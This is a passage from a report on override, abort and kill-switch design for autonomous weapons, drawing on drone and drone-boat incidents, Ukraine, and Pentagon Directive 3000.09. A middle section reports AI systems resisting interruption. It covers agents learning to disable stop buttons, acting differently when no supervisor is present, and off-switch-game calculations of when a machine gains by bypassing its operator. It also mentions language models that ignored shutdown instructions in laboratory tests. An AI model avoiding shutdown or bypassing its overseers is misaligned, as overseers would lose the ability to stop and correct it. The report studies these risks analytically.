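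The evidence on safety is weaker still. An autonomous system eliminates the risks of a slow officer and a broken radio link, but it can also stop a flight because of a badly chosen limit. In 2024 the first Kairos, a Japanese rocket, destroyed itself seconds after lift-off because its speed and thrust were lower than intended. It is unclear whether autonomous systems make fewer mistakes than officers, because both miss malfunctions or stop healthy rockets too rarely to compare with any confidence.

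### How combat differs from a rocket range

A range can prepare the area where debris will fall. Staff close the sea and airspace near the launch site. ProPublica reports that before Starship's seventh flight in January 2025, the FAA and the Space Force also planned no-fly zones further along the route, to be activated if the rocket exploded, which it did. A commander can rarely clear the ground under a weapon, so the wreckage of a stopped weapon may land on the people the override was meant to protect.

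Engineers also know a rocket's route before launch and can spend weeks calculating limits for that one flight. A loitering munition chooses its route while it searches, so its commander has to set a broader boundary. A rocket that stays within its limits seldom endangers anyone, so most of the danger can be judged from its position, but a munition can endanger people without leaving its boundary.

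Nobody on a range is trying to defeat the destruct system. The autonomous units in NASA's description rely partly on GPS, and an enemy who jams GPS can affect all of a weapon's receivers at once. If weapons destroyed themselves whenever their position data became unreliable, the enemy could bring them down with a jammer. Test missiles need a destruct system only for flights over a friendly range, and operational nuclear missiles don't carry one.

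Finally, the safe state for an uncrewed rocket is nearly always destruction at a height where the debris will land away from people. A false stop destroys a rocket and its cargo, so ranges can accept that loss rather than risk missing a necessary stop. A crew that depends on a weapon for protection often cannot make the same choice, because a false stop could leave it undefended.

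## What should a weapon do when the link to its operator is lost, jammed or compromised?

An operator can recall a distant weapon only over a link that works and that nobody else controls. The link can fail on its own, or an enemy can jam it with radio noise or compromise it by sending commands that the weapon accepts as genuine.

Operators who can physically reach a weapon have a way to disable it if the link fails. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* describes how the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots. Its operators had physical access to it, so they could disable it before it hit any more. A software kill switch helps only if the link is up and the weapon still responds to commands. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a weapon far from its operator will do when no signal arrives.

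### Preset responses to a lost link

A weapon usually starts its preset response after it has received no signal for a set time. If this wait is too short, the weapon breaks off its mission at every brief dropout. If it is too long, the weapon travels far without supervision. A drone flying at 50 metres a second with a one-minute wait covers three kilometres before it responds. Designers also have to choose the response, and every option is dangerous in some situations.

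| Preset response | In crowded airspace | At sea | Near civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold or circle | Other aircraft must avoid it until its fuel runs out | It may block a shipping lane | A live warhead stays overhead |
| Return to base | It may cross other aircraft's routes | It may lead an enemy to the ship that launched it | It may fly over homes with a fault on board |
| Land, or idle if it is a boat | It needs a clear path down | It drifts, and other vessels may hit it | Anyone may find an armed weapon on the ground |
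| Self-destruct | Wreckage falls through the traffic below | Often the least harmful choice over open water | Wreckage may fall on people |
| Continue the attack | Nobody can call it off a misidentified aircraft | A neutral ship may have entered the area | Civilians may have arrived since the last contact |

The response also depends on which equipment still works after the link fails, because returning to base requires navigation, an engine and controls, while crashing requires very little. In February 2009 an electrical fault cut all communication with an American MQ-1B Predator drone near Joint Base Balad in Iraq. The aircraft ran its preset termination routine, which shut down the engine and put it into an unrecoverable spin. Over a town, this could have killed people. According to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), the crash destroyed the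 drone, worth almost $4.5 million, but hurt nobody and damaged nothing else.

Another Predator lost contact that May and did not return to its base. Air Combat Command presumed it had crashed, but nobody found it. In 2017 the U.S. Air Force lost another Predator after its link failed for unknown reasons, and investigators finished their work without finding the wreckage. In cases like these, it is hard to tell whether the preset response failed or never started.

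A link can also fail at a bad moment. One MQ-9 Reaper, a larger armed drone, lost its uplink as it touched down and automatically began to climb away for another landing attempt. U.S. Air Force investigators blamed the lost uplink and the crew. The pilot did not carry out the procedure for the climb, the sensor operator did not check the throttle and pitch settings, and the pilot then made a stall worse by over-controlling. As on Air France Flight 447, the crew mishandled the situation that an automatic response left them in.

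Smithsonian Magazine describes dead satellite links as one source of trouble for drones and cites a *Washington Post* investigation that counted 418 major drone crashes after 2001. Crash counts can't show how often preset responses to a lost link work, because they leave out every case where the drone returned safely.

### A Reaper over Afghanistan and a Fire Scout near Washington

On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* confirms that the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country and a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. It hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

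The rest comes from documents that WikiLeaks released. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), relaying a *New York Times* account of them, says the armed drone was heading for Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile. The operator regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into the mountain.

If the leaked account is right, another aircraft served as the override. That worked for a single large drone with some distance left to the border, but an air force could hardly send a fighter after each of several dozen small munitions. The account also shows a drawback of immediate self-destruction, because the link may come back. A drone that flies on for a while could still reconnect, but it risks crossing a border with live weapons.

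The MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, was supposed to fly home if it lost its link. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with one about 75 minutes after take-off, and it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy commander as saying of the automatic return, "That did not happen as planned." The Navy told FlightGlobal that it had found a software anomaly, and it restricted Fire Scout flights.

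A Navy spokesman played down the danger, saying the helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. IEEE Spectrum, drawing on the *New York Times*, reported that the operators needed about 30 minutes to regain control and that the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter.

A preset return is software, so it can contain a fault that nobody sees until the link fails. Engineers can look for such faults by deliberately cutting the link over an empty test range. The operators regained control of the helicopter by switching to a different ground control station, but this would not have helped if the trouble had been in the helicopter's only receiver.

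### The drone boats of 2025

A boat that stops can be hazardous, although stopping looks like a safer choice for a boat because it floats when its engine idles. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and idled automatically, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Over a dozen boats idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them in. The reports describe rejected inputs rather than a lost link, but a designer might well choose the same response for both.

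The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril, whose Lattice software the boats used, acknowledged what appears to be the same event. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said crews towed several boats ashore after a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. The dispute is about how serious the event was. In a follow-up report that the *Journal* saw, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software.

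Two months later, in a test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to videos obtained by Reuters. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. Idling is safe only if everything moving nearby can detect the boat and steer clear.

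In June a boat had done the opposite and started when it should have stayed passive. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes a support vessel towing a drone boat out to sea when the drone boat's autonomy, which had been turned off, came on. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects, which was presumably impossible while it was tied to the towboat. The drone boat sped up, slowed down and swerved until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain had no control that could stop the drone boat. Another crew pulled him out, and he escaped serious injury.

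According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the autonomy mode. L3Harris, which supplied the software, said that the operator was not its employee. The boats then received a physical button to block such accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode. The problem arose through a working remote link, which allowed the operator to remove the lock by mistake from a distance.

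### Jamming and onboard targeting in Ukraine

Because of jamming in Ukraine, a drone's preset response to a lost link can determine whether it is useful at all. Chomsky relays a company statement from Anduril that early in the war, electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Jamming would easily have defeated a drone that turned back whenever it lost its link.

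Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions, the enemy jams 40 percent of the links before the final dive, and one attack in a hundred is heading for a wrong target. If the munitions need the operator's continued permission to attack, the jamming stops 396 correct attacks and 4 mistaken ones. If they continue unless they receive an abort, all 400 attacks go ahead, and nobody can stop the 4 mistaken ones. An army under attack has a strong incentive to choose the second design, although 4 mistaken attacks in a city may do more harm than failing to carry out 396 correct ones.

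The usual compromise is "last mile" guidance, in which a remote pilot selects the target and software steers the final stretch. Kramer (2026) describes it in his *New York Times* investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. A press report copied in the AI Incident Database describes a Ukrainian drone of this type, the Bumblebee, hitting a building that human-piloted drones had missed. If jamming cuts the link during the final stretch, the pilot can no longer abort the strike, but at least a person saw the target shortly beforehand.

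Fully autonomous targeting removes that earlier check as well. The BBC reports that Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's forces, examined a drone that neither sent nor received signals, so nobody could jam or recall it. Another reason to build such weapons, besides avoiding jamming, is to protect drone pilots, who Kramer notes have become prime targets.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage. Later reports suggest that both sides have gone further in some cases. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays, as unconfirmed, a claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided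 Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the *New York Times* that his country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

An army can resist jamming and still leave the decision to strike with a human. Outlook India (2026) points out that a drone may navigate by camera and still need an operator to approve its target. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable keeps the operator's video feed and abort command working, but it limits the drone's range, and the operator loses control if it breaks.

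### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reports that operators had programmed it to fly towards a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told him that the drone then chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of autonomous targeting system killing civilians.

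The evidence that the drones were autonomous comes mainly from wreckage. They had no antennas, and Ukrainian air defence officials told the *Times* that none of the half-dozen aircraft in the group emitted radio traffic. Recovered drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, which Nvidia identified from photographs. The computer alone is little evidence of autonomous targeting, because the same model could be used for navigation. The unencrypted software is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said it contained terrain images for navigation and the types of object the drone had been trained to attack.

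Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting, so the account rests on Ukrainian officials, specialists and forensic examination. The software is better evidence of what the drone could do than of what it did in its last seconds. The deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation failure rather than the choice of target, since Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach. People were sheltering below the wall it struck.

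An operator watching the video might have seen the building and tried to make the drone climb. But people had chosen the petrol station as the target, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* (2026) describes strikes like this one as part of a systematic campaign against civilian fuel supplies. An abort link protects bystanders only if the person using it wants to spare them. Even without a link, a fuze that stayed unarmed until the drone had a clear path to its target might have reduced the harm, but only if the building was far enough from the station.

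### The abort channel as a target

An abort channel gives the enemy something to attack. An enemy who blocks the channel can keep the operator from stopping the weapon, and one who imitates its signals can cause false stops at will. A weapon without a receiver can't be attacked in either way, but nobody can recall it after a mistake.

This dilemma is most extreme for nuclear missiles, and those in service carry no destruct system. After an accidental or unauthorised launch, one would give the owning government a chance to prevent a catastrophe and perhaps retaliation.

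The main objection is that an enemy who obtained the destruct codes could destroy the missiles in flight, so the missiles would no longer deter anyone. Even an unfounded suspicion of a leak might make a government doubt its own forces. A second objection is that leaders might order a launch too readily if they believed they could cancel it.

Giving each missile its own code would partly answer the main objection, because a stolen code would then expose only one missile. A receiver that worked only in the first minutes of flight would also give an enemy less time to exploit it. But this limit would make the override less useful, because officials would have to recognise the launch as a mistake within those same minutes, with little time for the human decisions that the device is meant to allow.

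The balance is easier to strike for a loitering munition that the operator can send back to circling, because the munition loses only one pass if the operator gives that command by mistake or an enemy forges it.

Authentication makes it much harder to imitate the operator. Each command carries a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, and the weapon ignores commands without a valid code. This doesn't help against jamming, and it can't establish whether the sender meant to send the command. For example, the operator on the dock who unlocked the drone boat in June 2025 didn't need forged credentials to do so.

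Designers can give the abort channel the power to stop an attack but not to start one, change its target or remove a safety limit. Someone who broke into the channel could then cause false stops but could not turn the weapon on its owners. This restriction becomes more important as weapons gain autonomy. According to Defense One, a hacker has to replicate the controls of a remotely piloted aircraft to operate it, but would only have to alter the high-level instructions of an autonomous one, which would carry out the rest by itself.

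A separate channel for the abort command protects against accidents as well as attacks. If the channel has its own receiver, its own power supply and a direct connection to the firing circuit, it can still work after the main computer has crashed. The channels must be fully separate, as with the duplicate equipment on rockets. Two receivers that share an antenna can fail together, and an enemy may be able to jam both channels at once.

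### False data and shared flaws in onboard overrides

An onboard override still works when an enemy jams the operator's link. It can also protect a weapon whose link is compromised, provided that no radio message can change the override's limits. For example, if an intruder orders a munition to attack a city outside its fixed boundary, the override can turn the munition back.

But the monitor still depends on sensors, which an enemy can deceive. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If a drone's monitor cancelled any attack on an object it could not recognise, the sheeting would trigger that override. The army that launched the drone would count this as a false stop and might make the monitor less cautious, which would weaken the protection for everyone else near a target.

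Navigation by terrain images, which the Zaporizhzhia drone used, makes a boundary less dependent on satellite signals. It can still fail when smoke, snow or bombing changes the view. If the camera and the satellite receiver then give different positions, the monitor needs a rule for which one to use. An enemy who can influence one of them may be able to exploit that rule.

Scharre warns that hacking, enemy manipulation or a software error could cause "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. Their overrides could also fail together if every weapon carries the same monitor, because an input that causes one monitor to err may do the same to the rest. An enemy can wait to use such an input until it matters most.

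The boats that idled in May 2025 are a small example of a fleet-wide stop. If each of 30 boats had an independent one-in-ten chance of idling, the Navy would expect to lose about three and could plan for that. The chance of more than a dozen idling together would be only about one in 430,000. But the boats shared a software fault, and more than a dozen idled in a single exercise. This led to a night of towing, but in battle a force that stopped all at once would be defenceless.

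A Defense One article proposes "human circuit breakers" for weapons, modelled on those in stock markets, so that people can halt a system that begins to fail. In May 2010 an automated trade interacted with high-speed trading algorithms, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices plunge. Halting weapons in combat is harder because the command has to reach systems that may be scattered and jammed, whereas an exchange can stop trading on its own computers.

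Some protections against shared flaws work without a link. A military can fit different parts of its fleet with different monitors, written by separate teams, but it then has to test and maintain each one. A commander can also launch a few weapons first and keep the rest locked until somebody has seen what the first ones hit. This slows the attack but keeps most of the weapons where a person can disable them by hand.

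## Could a learning system come to avoid its own off switch?

An override can break, lose its signal or fall under an enemy's control. Trial-and-error training may also reward software for behaviour that makes a stop less likely. The evidence for this comes from mathematics and toy simulations, not from weapons.

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and repeats whatever has earned the most. Suppose a drone earns its reward by completing missions, and its operator sometimes ends one early. The shortened missions earn less, so training reinforces any behaviour that happens to prevent an interruption, even if the software has no survival instinct and no concept of a switch. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that blocks access to its stop button while trying random actions. That trial runs longer and earns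 more, so the robot becomes more likely to block the button again.

A system can learn to avoid being shut down without tampering with its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners value the outdoor work more.

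A drone could reduce the number of aborts by choosing better targets, which its operators would welcome, or by choosing targets they can't see clearly. A reward that counts only completed missions doesn't distinguish between the two.

A mechanical fault in the switch, such as fused contacts, is a separate problem from learned avoidance. The fault does not depend on any benefit to the weapon, so a technician can find it by pressing the switch on the ground. A system that has learned to avoid shutdown may do so only in situations like those where avoidance increased its reward in training, so its switch could pass every ground test. Hadfield-Menell's slides *The Off Switch* similarly distinguish "ordinary" engineering challenges, such as the cost of a shutdown, from the "extraordinary" one of a machine that acts to prevent shutdown.

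### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the person, including disabling the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but has only an uncertain estimate of what that is.

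Suppose the action is an attack worth +10 to a commander if the target is right and −20 if it is wrong, and the weapon's software puts the chance of a right target at 60 percent. The three choices are worth:

attack at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

switch off: 0

wait for an operator who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting helps because the operator allows a good attack and stops a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the operator is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

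Real operators make mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, which falls below zero once the operator errs more than 43 percent of the time. The software would then do better to switch itself off. When it is more confident in the target, the alternative to waiting becomes an attack without permission, and a much smaller error rate is enough to make that the better choice:

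| Chance that the target is right | Value of attacking at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Operator error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Overconfidence is therefore dangerous in such a machine. With these payoffs, a weapon that was wrongly 99.6 percent confident, like the image-recognition networks Scharre cites, would calculate that it should bypass any operator who erred more than about 0.8 percent of the time. Engineers can't solve this simply by programming in extreme doubt, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

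Their model of human error is also optimistic, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. The *Gettysburg*'s watch erred when the lives of two friendly aircrews were at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

The game also assumes that waiting for the operator's answer loses no points. In the 90 percent case, waiting for a perfect operator gains only 2 points over attacking at once, so any delay that loses more than 2 points makes attacking without approval the better choice. A ship's gun facing an incoming missile would often be in that position.

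Even a perfect operator may not be enough if the operator and the machine know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the program knows which system the deletion code suits. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, but is worth +5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

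If the program always asks, the person refuses if they have the old system and agrees if they have the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the program runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though the person never reasons badly. This is because old code can do little harm and the person can't tell which code is waiting to run.

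Operators and weapons may divide information in a similar way. An operator might know where friendly troops are, while the weapon sees the target more closely. Garber and colleagues also show that a machine that already has all the person's information loses nothing by never asking. An operator who sees only the weapon's own video comes close to this case. Giving the operator more information does not always help, because in some versions of the game it makes the machine wait less often.

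These results apply to a machine that calculates what is best for its commander. A program that only recognises tanks does not do this, so the game is more useful for designing future systems than for predicting how present ones will behave.

### Interruptions during training

Orseau and Armstrong change how the software learns, so that interruptions leave no lasting mark on its behaviour. Reinforcement-learning software often keeps an estimate of the reward each action leads to. After every step, it corrects that estimate using the reward it has just received and the value of the next action. Two standard methods differ in which next action they count:

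- Q-learning counts the best next action available, whatever happens next.
- Sarsa counts the action that actually follows, even if a person forced it.

When an operator forces a robot to stop, the learning algorithm Sarsa lowers its estimate of the value of the actions that led to the stop, while Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa does the same after a small change that makes it learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption. For example, a warehouse robot trained this way would keep going outside even if people repeatedly carried it back in.

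Leike, Martic and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested this prediction in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Their simulated agent had to pass through a corridor where it had a 50 percent chance of being interrupted, which left it stuck until the end of the run. It could take a detour to press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, a program that learns from the actions it actually takes, as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored the button, but only with a small change to how it recorded forced actions.

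The proofs depend on conditions that weapons rarely meet. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the agent must be able to reach any situation from any other, and a drone can't return to the situation before it destroyed a house. The stop command must also sometimes fail during training, though less and less often, because software that always stops at the same point never learns what would happen next. Such failures are tolerable in a simulator but not with live ammunition. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way.

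Training that ignores aborts also assumes that the designers have given the software the right reward, so that it has nothing to learn from being stopped. The off-switch game instead treats a stop as evidence that the machine's estimate was wrong. An operator who aborts an attack has often seen something the weapon missed, and training that ignores aborts discards that information. Developers could record why operators aborted and use those records to correct the target-recognition software separately.

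Riedl and Harrison suggest hiding the interruption instead. When someone presses the button, the robot's sensor inputs switch to a simulation of its surroundings, and its commands go to a simulated body. The person can then move the real robot to safety while the software continues to collect reward.

A test of this idea used a grid world where an agent earned 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. Without interruptions, the agent scored 9,967. When interruptions began only after training, its score fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button because it had not learned that doing so would raise its score. When interruptions occurred during training, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the 10-point cell, and it scored 9,945. With the simulation, it left the button alone and again scored 9,967, despite spending 263 steps away from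 that cell.

In the full design, the learning version of the software returns to reality and takes over only after a copy has brought the real robot back to work. When Riedl and Harrison left out this stage and changed the button's position and the rewards, the agent always disabled the button.

The paper offers no formal proof, and the method is not guaranteed to work if the software can inspect and change its own code. A weapon would also need a convincing simulation of a battlefield, ready at any moment. Somebody would have to control the real weapon in the meantime, which may be impossible if jamming has cut the link.

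### The drone story of 2023

The best-known example of a weapon turning on its operator is a story about a test that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what he called a simulated test. According to PolitiFact, the drone in his account was meant to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator when given a "no-go". In the version that spread online, developers then trained the drone not to attack the operator, and it attacked the communications tower instead.

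Hamilton soon corrected himself. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes the society's notice that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, but this was his opinion rather than a test result.

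The story makes sense only if the drone could fire unless somebody objected, or if its software could ignore the operator's answer. A drone that really needed a person's approval to fire couldn't have fired at the operator without it, and would gain nothing by killing the only person who could give it. The story also requires training in which the drone could attack the operator without penalty.

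### Whether a weapon could resist a stop command

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, apply the same worry to weapons in general. They criticise a draft text from the United Nations talks for neglecting the risk that a weapon may "actively resist shutdown commands", which they call the stop button problem. In their scenario, commanders try to recall a unit as a conflict calms down, but its software treats the recall as contradicting its order to "defend at all costs", and the unit carries on.

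Their support for this claim is thin. They cite a theoretical paper from 2015 on how to design machines that accept correction, and they name no weapon or test in which resistance occurred. The scenario also depends on a design in which the recall command reaches the software as one more message to weigh against its mission. If the command disconnected the firing circuit directly, the weapon could not fire, whatever the software decided.

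A weapon could learn to resist in this way only if its software was trained on results that a stop would make worse, and if it controls something that affects whether the stop works. Many current weapons probably don't meet the first condition. The image classifier in Horowitz's tank-hunting munition learns to label pictures, and aborting an attack doesn't change the labels. The dogfighting software in the X-62A comes closer because it practised in billions of simulations, but the jet's safety trips are separate from it. Some language models have failed to comply with shutdown instructions in laboratory experiments, so the question would matter more if armies let such models carry out missions. Armies seldom publish how they train a weapon's software, so it is hard for outsiders to check the first condition.

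The timing of the learning also matters. Riedl and Harrison's agent left the button alone when the interruptions began after its training, which is a reason to freeze a weapon's software before deployment. But freezing also preserves any habits the software has already learned. If simulated operators aborted missions during training, the finished weapon may have learned to avoid being stopped. If an army later retrains the software on recorded missions, the software is still learning, though more slowly than it would in flight.

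Before launch, a physical firing inhibit outside the learned software addresses much of the concern, because it works whatever the software has learned. The protection is weaker after launch, when the abort has to arrive by radio and the software is steering. Suppose a drone in training lost fewer missions to aborts when it flew behind hills, where the signal was poor. It might learn to favour such routes without ever tampering with the switch. A separate monitor that ends the attack whenever the signal disappears would remove this advantage, but it would also make the attack easy to stop by jamming.

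Developers can look for this kind of habit by running the same simulated missions with and without the possibility of an abort, then comparing the routes and targets the software chooses. The software must not be able to tell which runs are tests. In another of the DeepMind grid worlds, taking a shortcut brought a penalty only when a supervisor was present, and the agent could detect the supervisor's presence. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

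## What overrides do law and military policy require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each country mostly decides what overrides its weapons must have. The United States has published detailed rules that require several kinds of override, but a weapon can comply even if nobody can recall it after launch.

In the general law of war, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Someone has to notice the error before the attack can be stopped. If a munition sends back no picture and accepts no commands, its crew can do almost nothing after launch, so they have to take precautions when they choose where, when and against what to release it.

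### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in 2023. Five of its provisions concern overrides:

| Situation | 2012 edition | 2023 edition | Type of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engagement exceeds its limits | End it or seek operator input (time limit only) | End it or obtain operator input (time, area and other constraints) | Autonomous, or an automatic halt followed by a human decision |
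| The operator wants to switch something off | Clear procedures for doing so | Same | Human-operated |
| A supervised weapon fails | Operator can end the engagement | Same | Human-operated |
| Communications fail | Some unmanned systems may not choose new targets | No equivalent | Autonomous |
| AI behaves in unintended ways | No equivalent | Ability to disengage or deactivate it | Either |

The clause on exceeding limits changed most between the editions. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition mentioned only time. A weapon that could not finish an engagement in the intended period had to end it or "seek" operator input before continuing. The 2023 edition adds geographic area and other constraints, and it replaces "seek" with "obtain". A generous reading of the 2012 text might let a weapon continue after sending a request that nobody answered. The 2023 wording requires a reply, so a weapon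 that has exceeded its limits and lost contact has to end the engagement by itself.

This requirement is the closest the directive comes to mandating an autonomous override, but it does not cover a wrong attack within the commander's limits. The earlier edition expected testing and training to ensure that weapons behaved this way, while the 2023 edition expects testing and training to provide only sufficient confidence that they will. The lower standard is more realistic because no amount of testing can rule out failure. Neither edition sets a numerical reliability requirement, whereas American rocket ranges require their destruct systems to have a predicted reliability of 0.999.

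Both editions clearly call for a human-operated override by requiring the operator's controls to include "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". They set no time limit for deactivation, and they do not require a deactivation command to reach a weapon that has already left the launcher. A crew that can switch off a launcher's automatic mode would seem to satisfy the clause even if it cannot recall missiles already fired.

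Related provisions help the operator notice a fault. The controls must give feedback on the system's status. The *Gettysburg*'s watch lacked this kind of information; they did not know that their IFF equipment had failed. Since 2023, the controls should also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

The Department of Defense added its 2020 ethical principles for artificial intelligence to the 2023 edition. One of them requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This principle covers more than the clause on time and area, because a weapon can behave in unintended ways within those limits. It does not specify who or what must recognise the behaviour, so either a cease-fire switch or an onboard monitor could satisfy it.

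Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Because reprogramming happens after the engagement, it may prevent a second mistaken attack but not the first.

### The missing clause on lost communications

The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected if communications failed or deteriorated. In this report's terms, the rule was an autonomous inhibit on new attacks. It did not require the weapon to abort an attack on a target that an operator had chosen before the link failed, so the "last mile" guidance common in Ukraine would have complied.

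The 2023 edition drops the rule against drones choosing their own targets after losing their link, for example to enemy jamming. The practical change is limited, because the 2012 edition already let a drone that broke the rule enter service if senior officials approved it. The 2023 edition normally requires the same kind of approval for a weapon with any mode in which it is meant to operate autonomously, and that would include choosing its own targets after losing its link.

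The 2023 edition no longer explicitly instructs designers to plan for a lost communications link. It lists degraded communications among the causes of failure and tells designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in general. Neither edition specifies whether a drone that loses its link should circle, return, land or crash.

### Human supervision and the senior review

The directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to have a human-operated override, but it makes some weapons that have one easier to field. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before they enter service. A supervised weapon can skip this review if it attacks only objects, not people, and defends certain bases, crewed vehicles or ships, or deployed drones. To count as supervised,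 it must let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The weapons that qualify for the exemption include fast defensive guns, which can fire a long burst before an operator reacts. The directive does not specify how much damage is unacceptable, so it is unclear whether an override that slow meets the definition. The exemption is still reasonable for a gun on a warship, since the gun fires at incoming missiles and the crew can physically disable it.

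That justification is weaker for the weapons the Pentagon added in 2023. The exemption now covers networked defences in which the weapon is not located at the base it protects, as well as supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. There may be nobody near such a weapon, and its supervisor may depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

Outside these categories, senior officials may approve a munition that nobody can recall. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so a weapon would still have to end an engagement or obtain operator input when it exceeds its limits.

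### American policy in 2026

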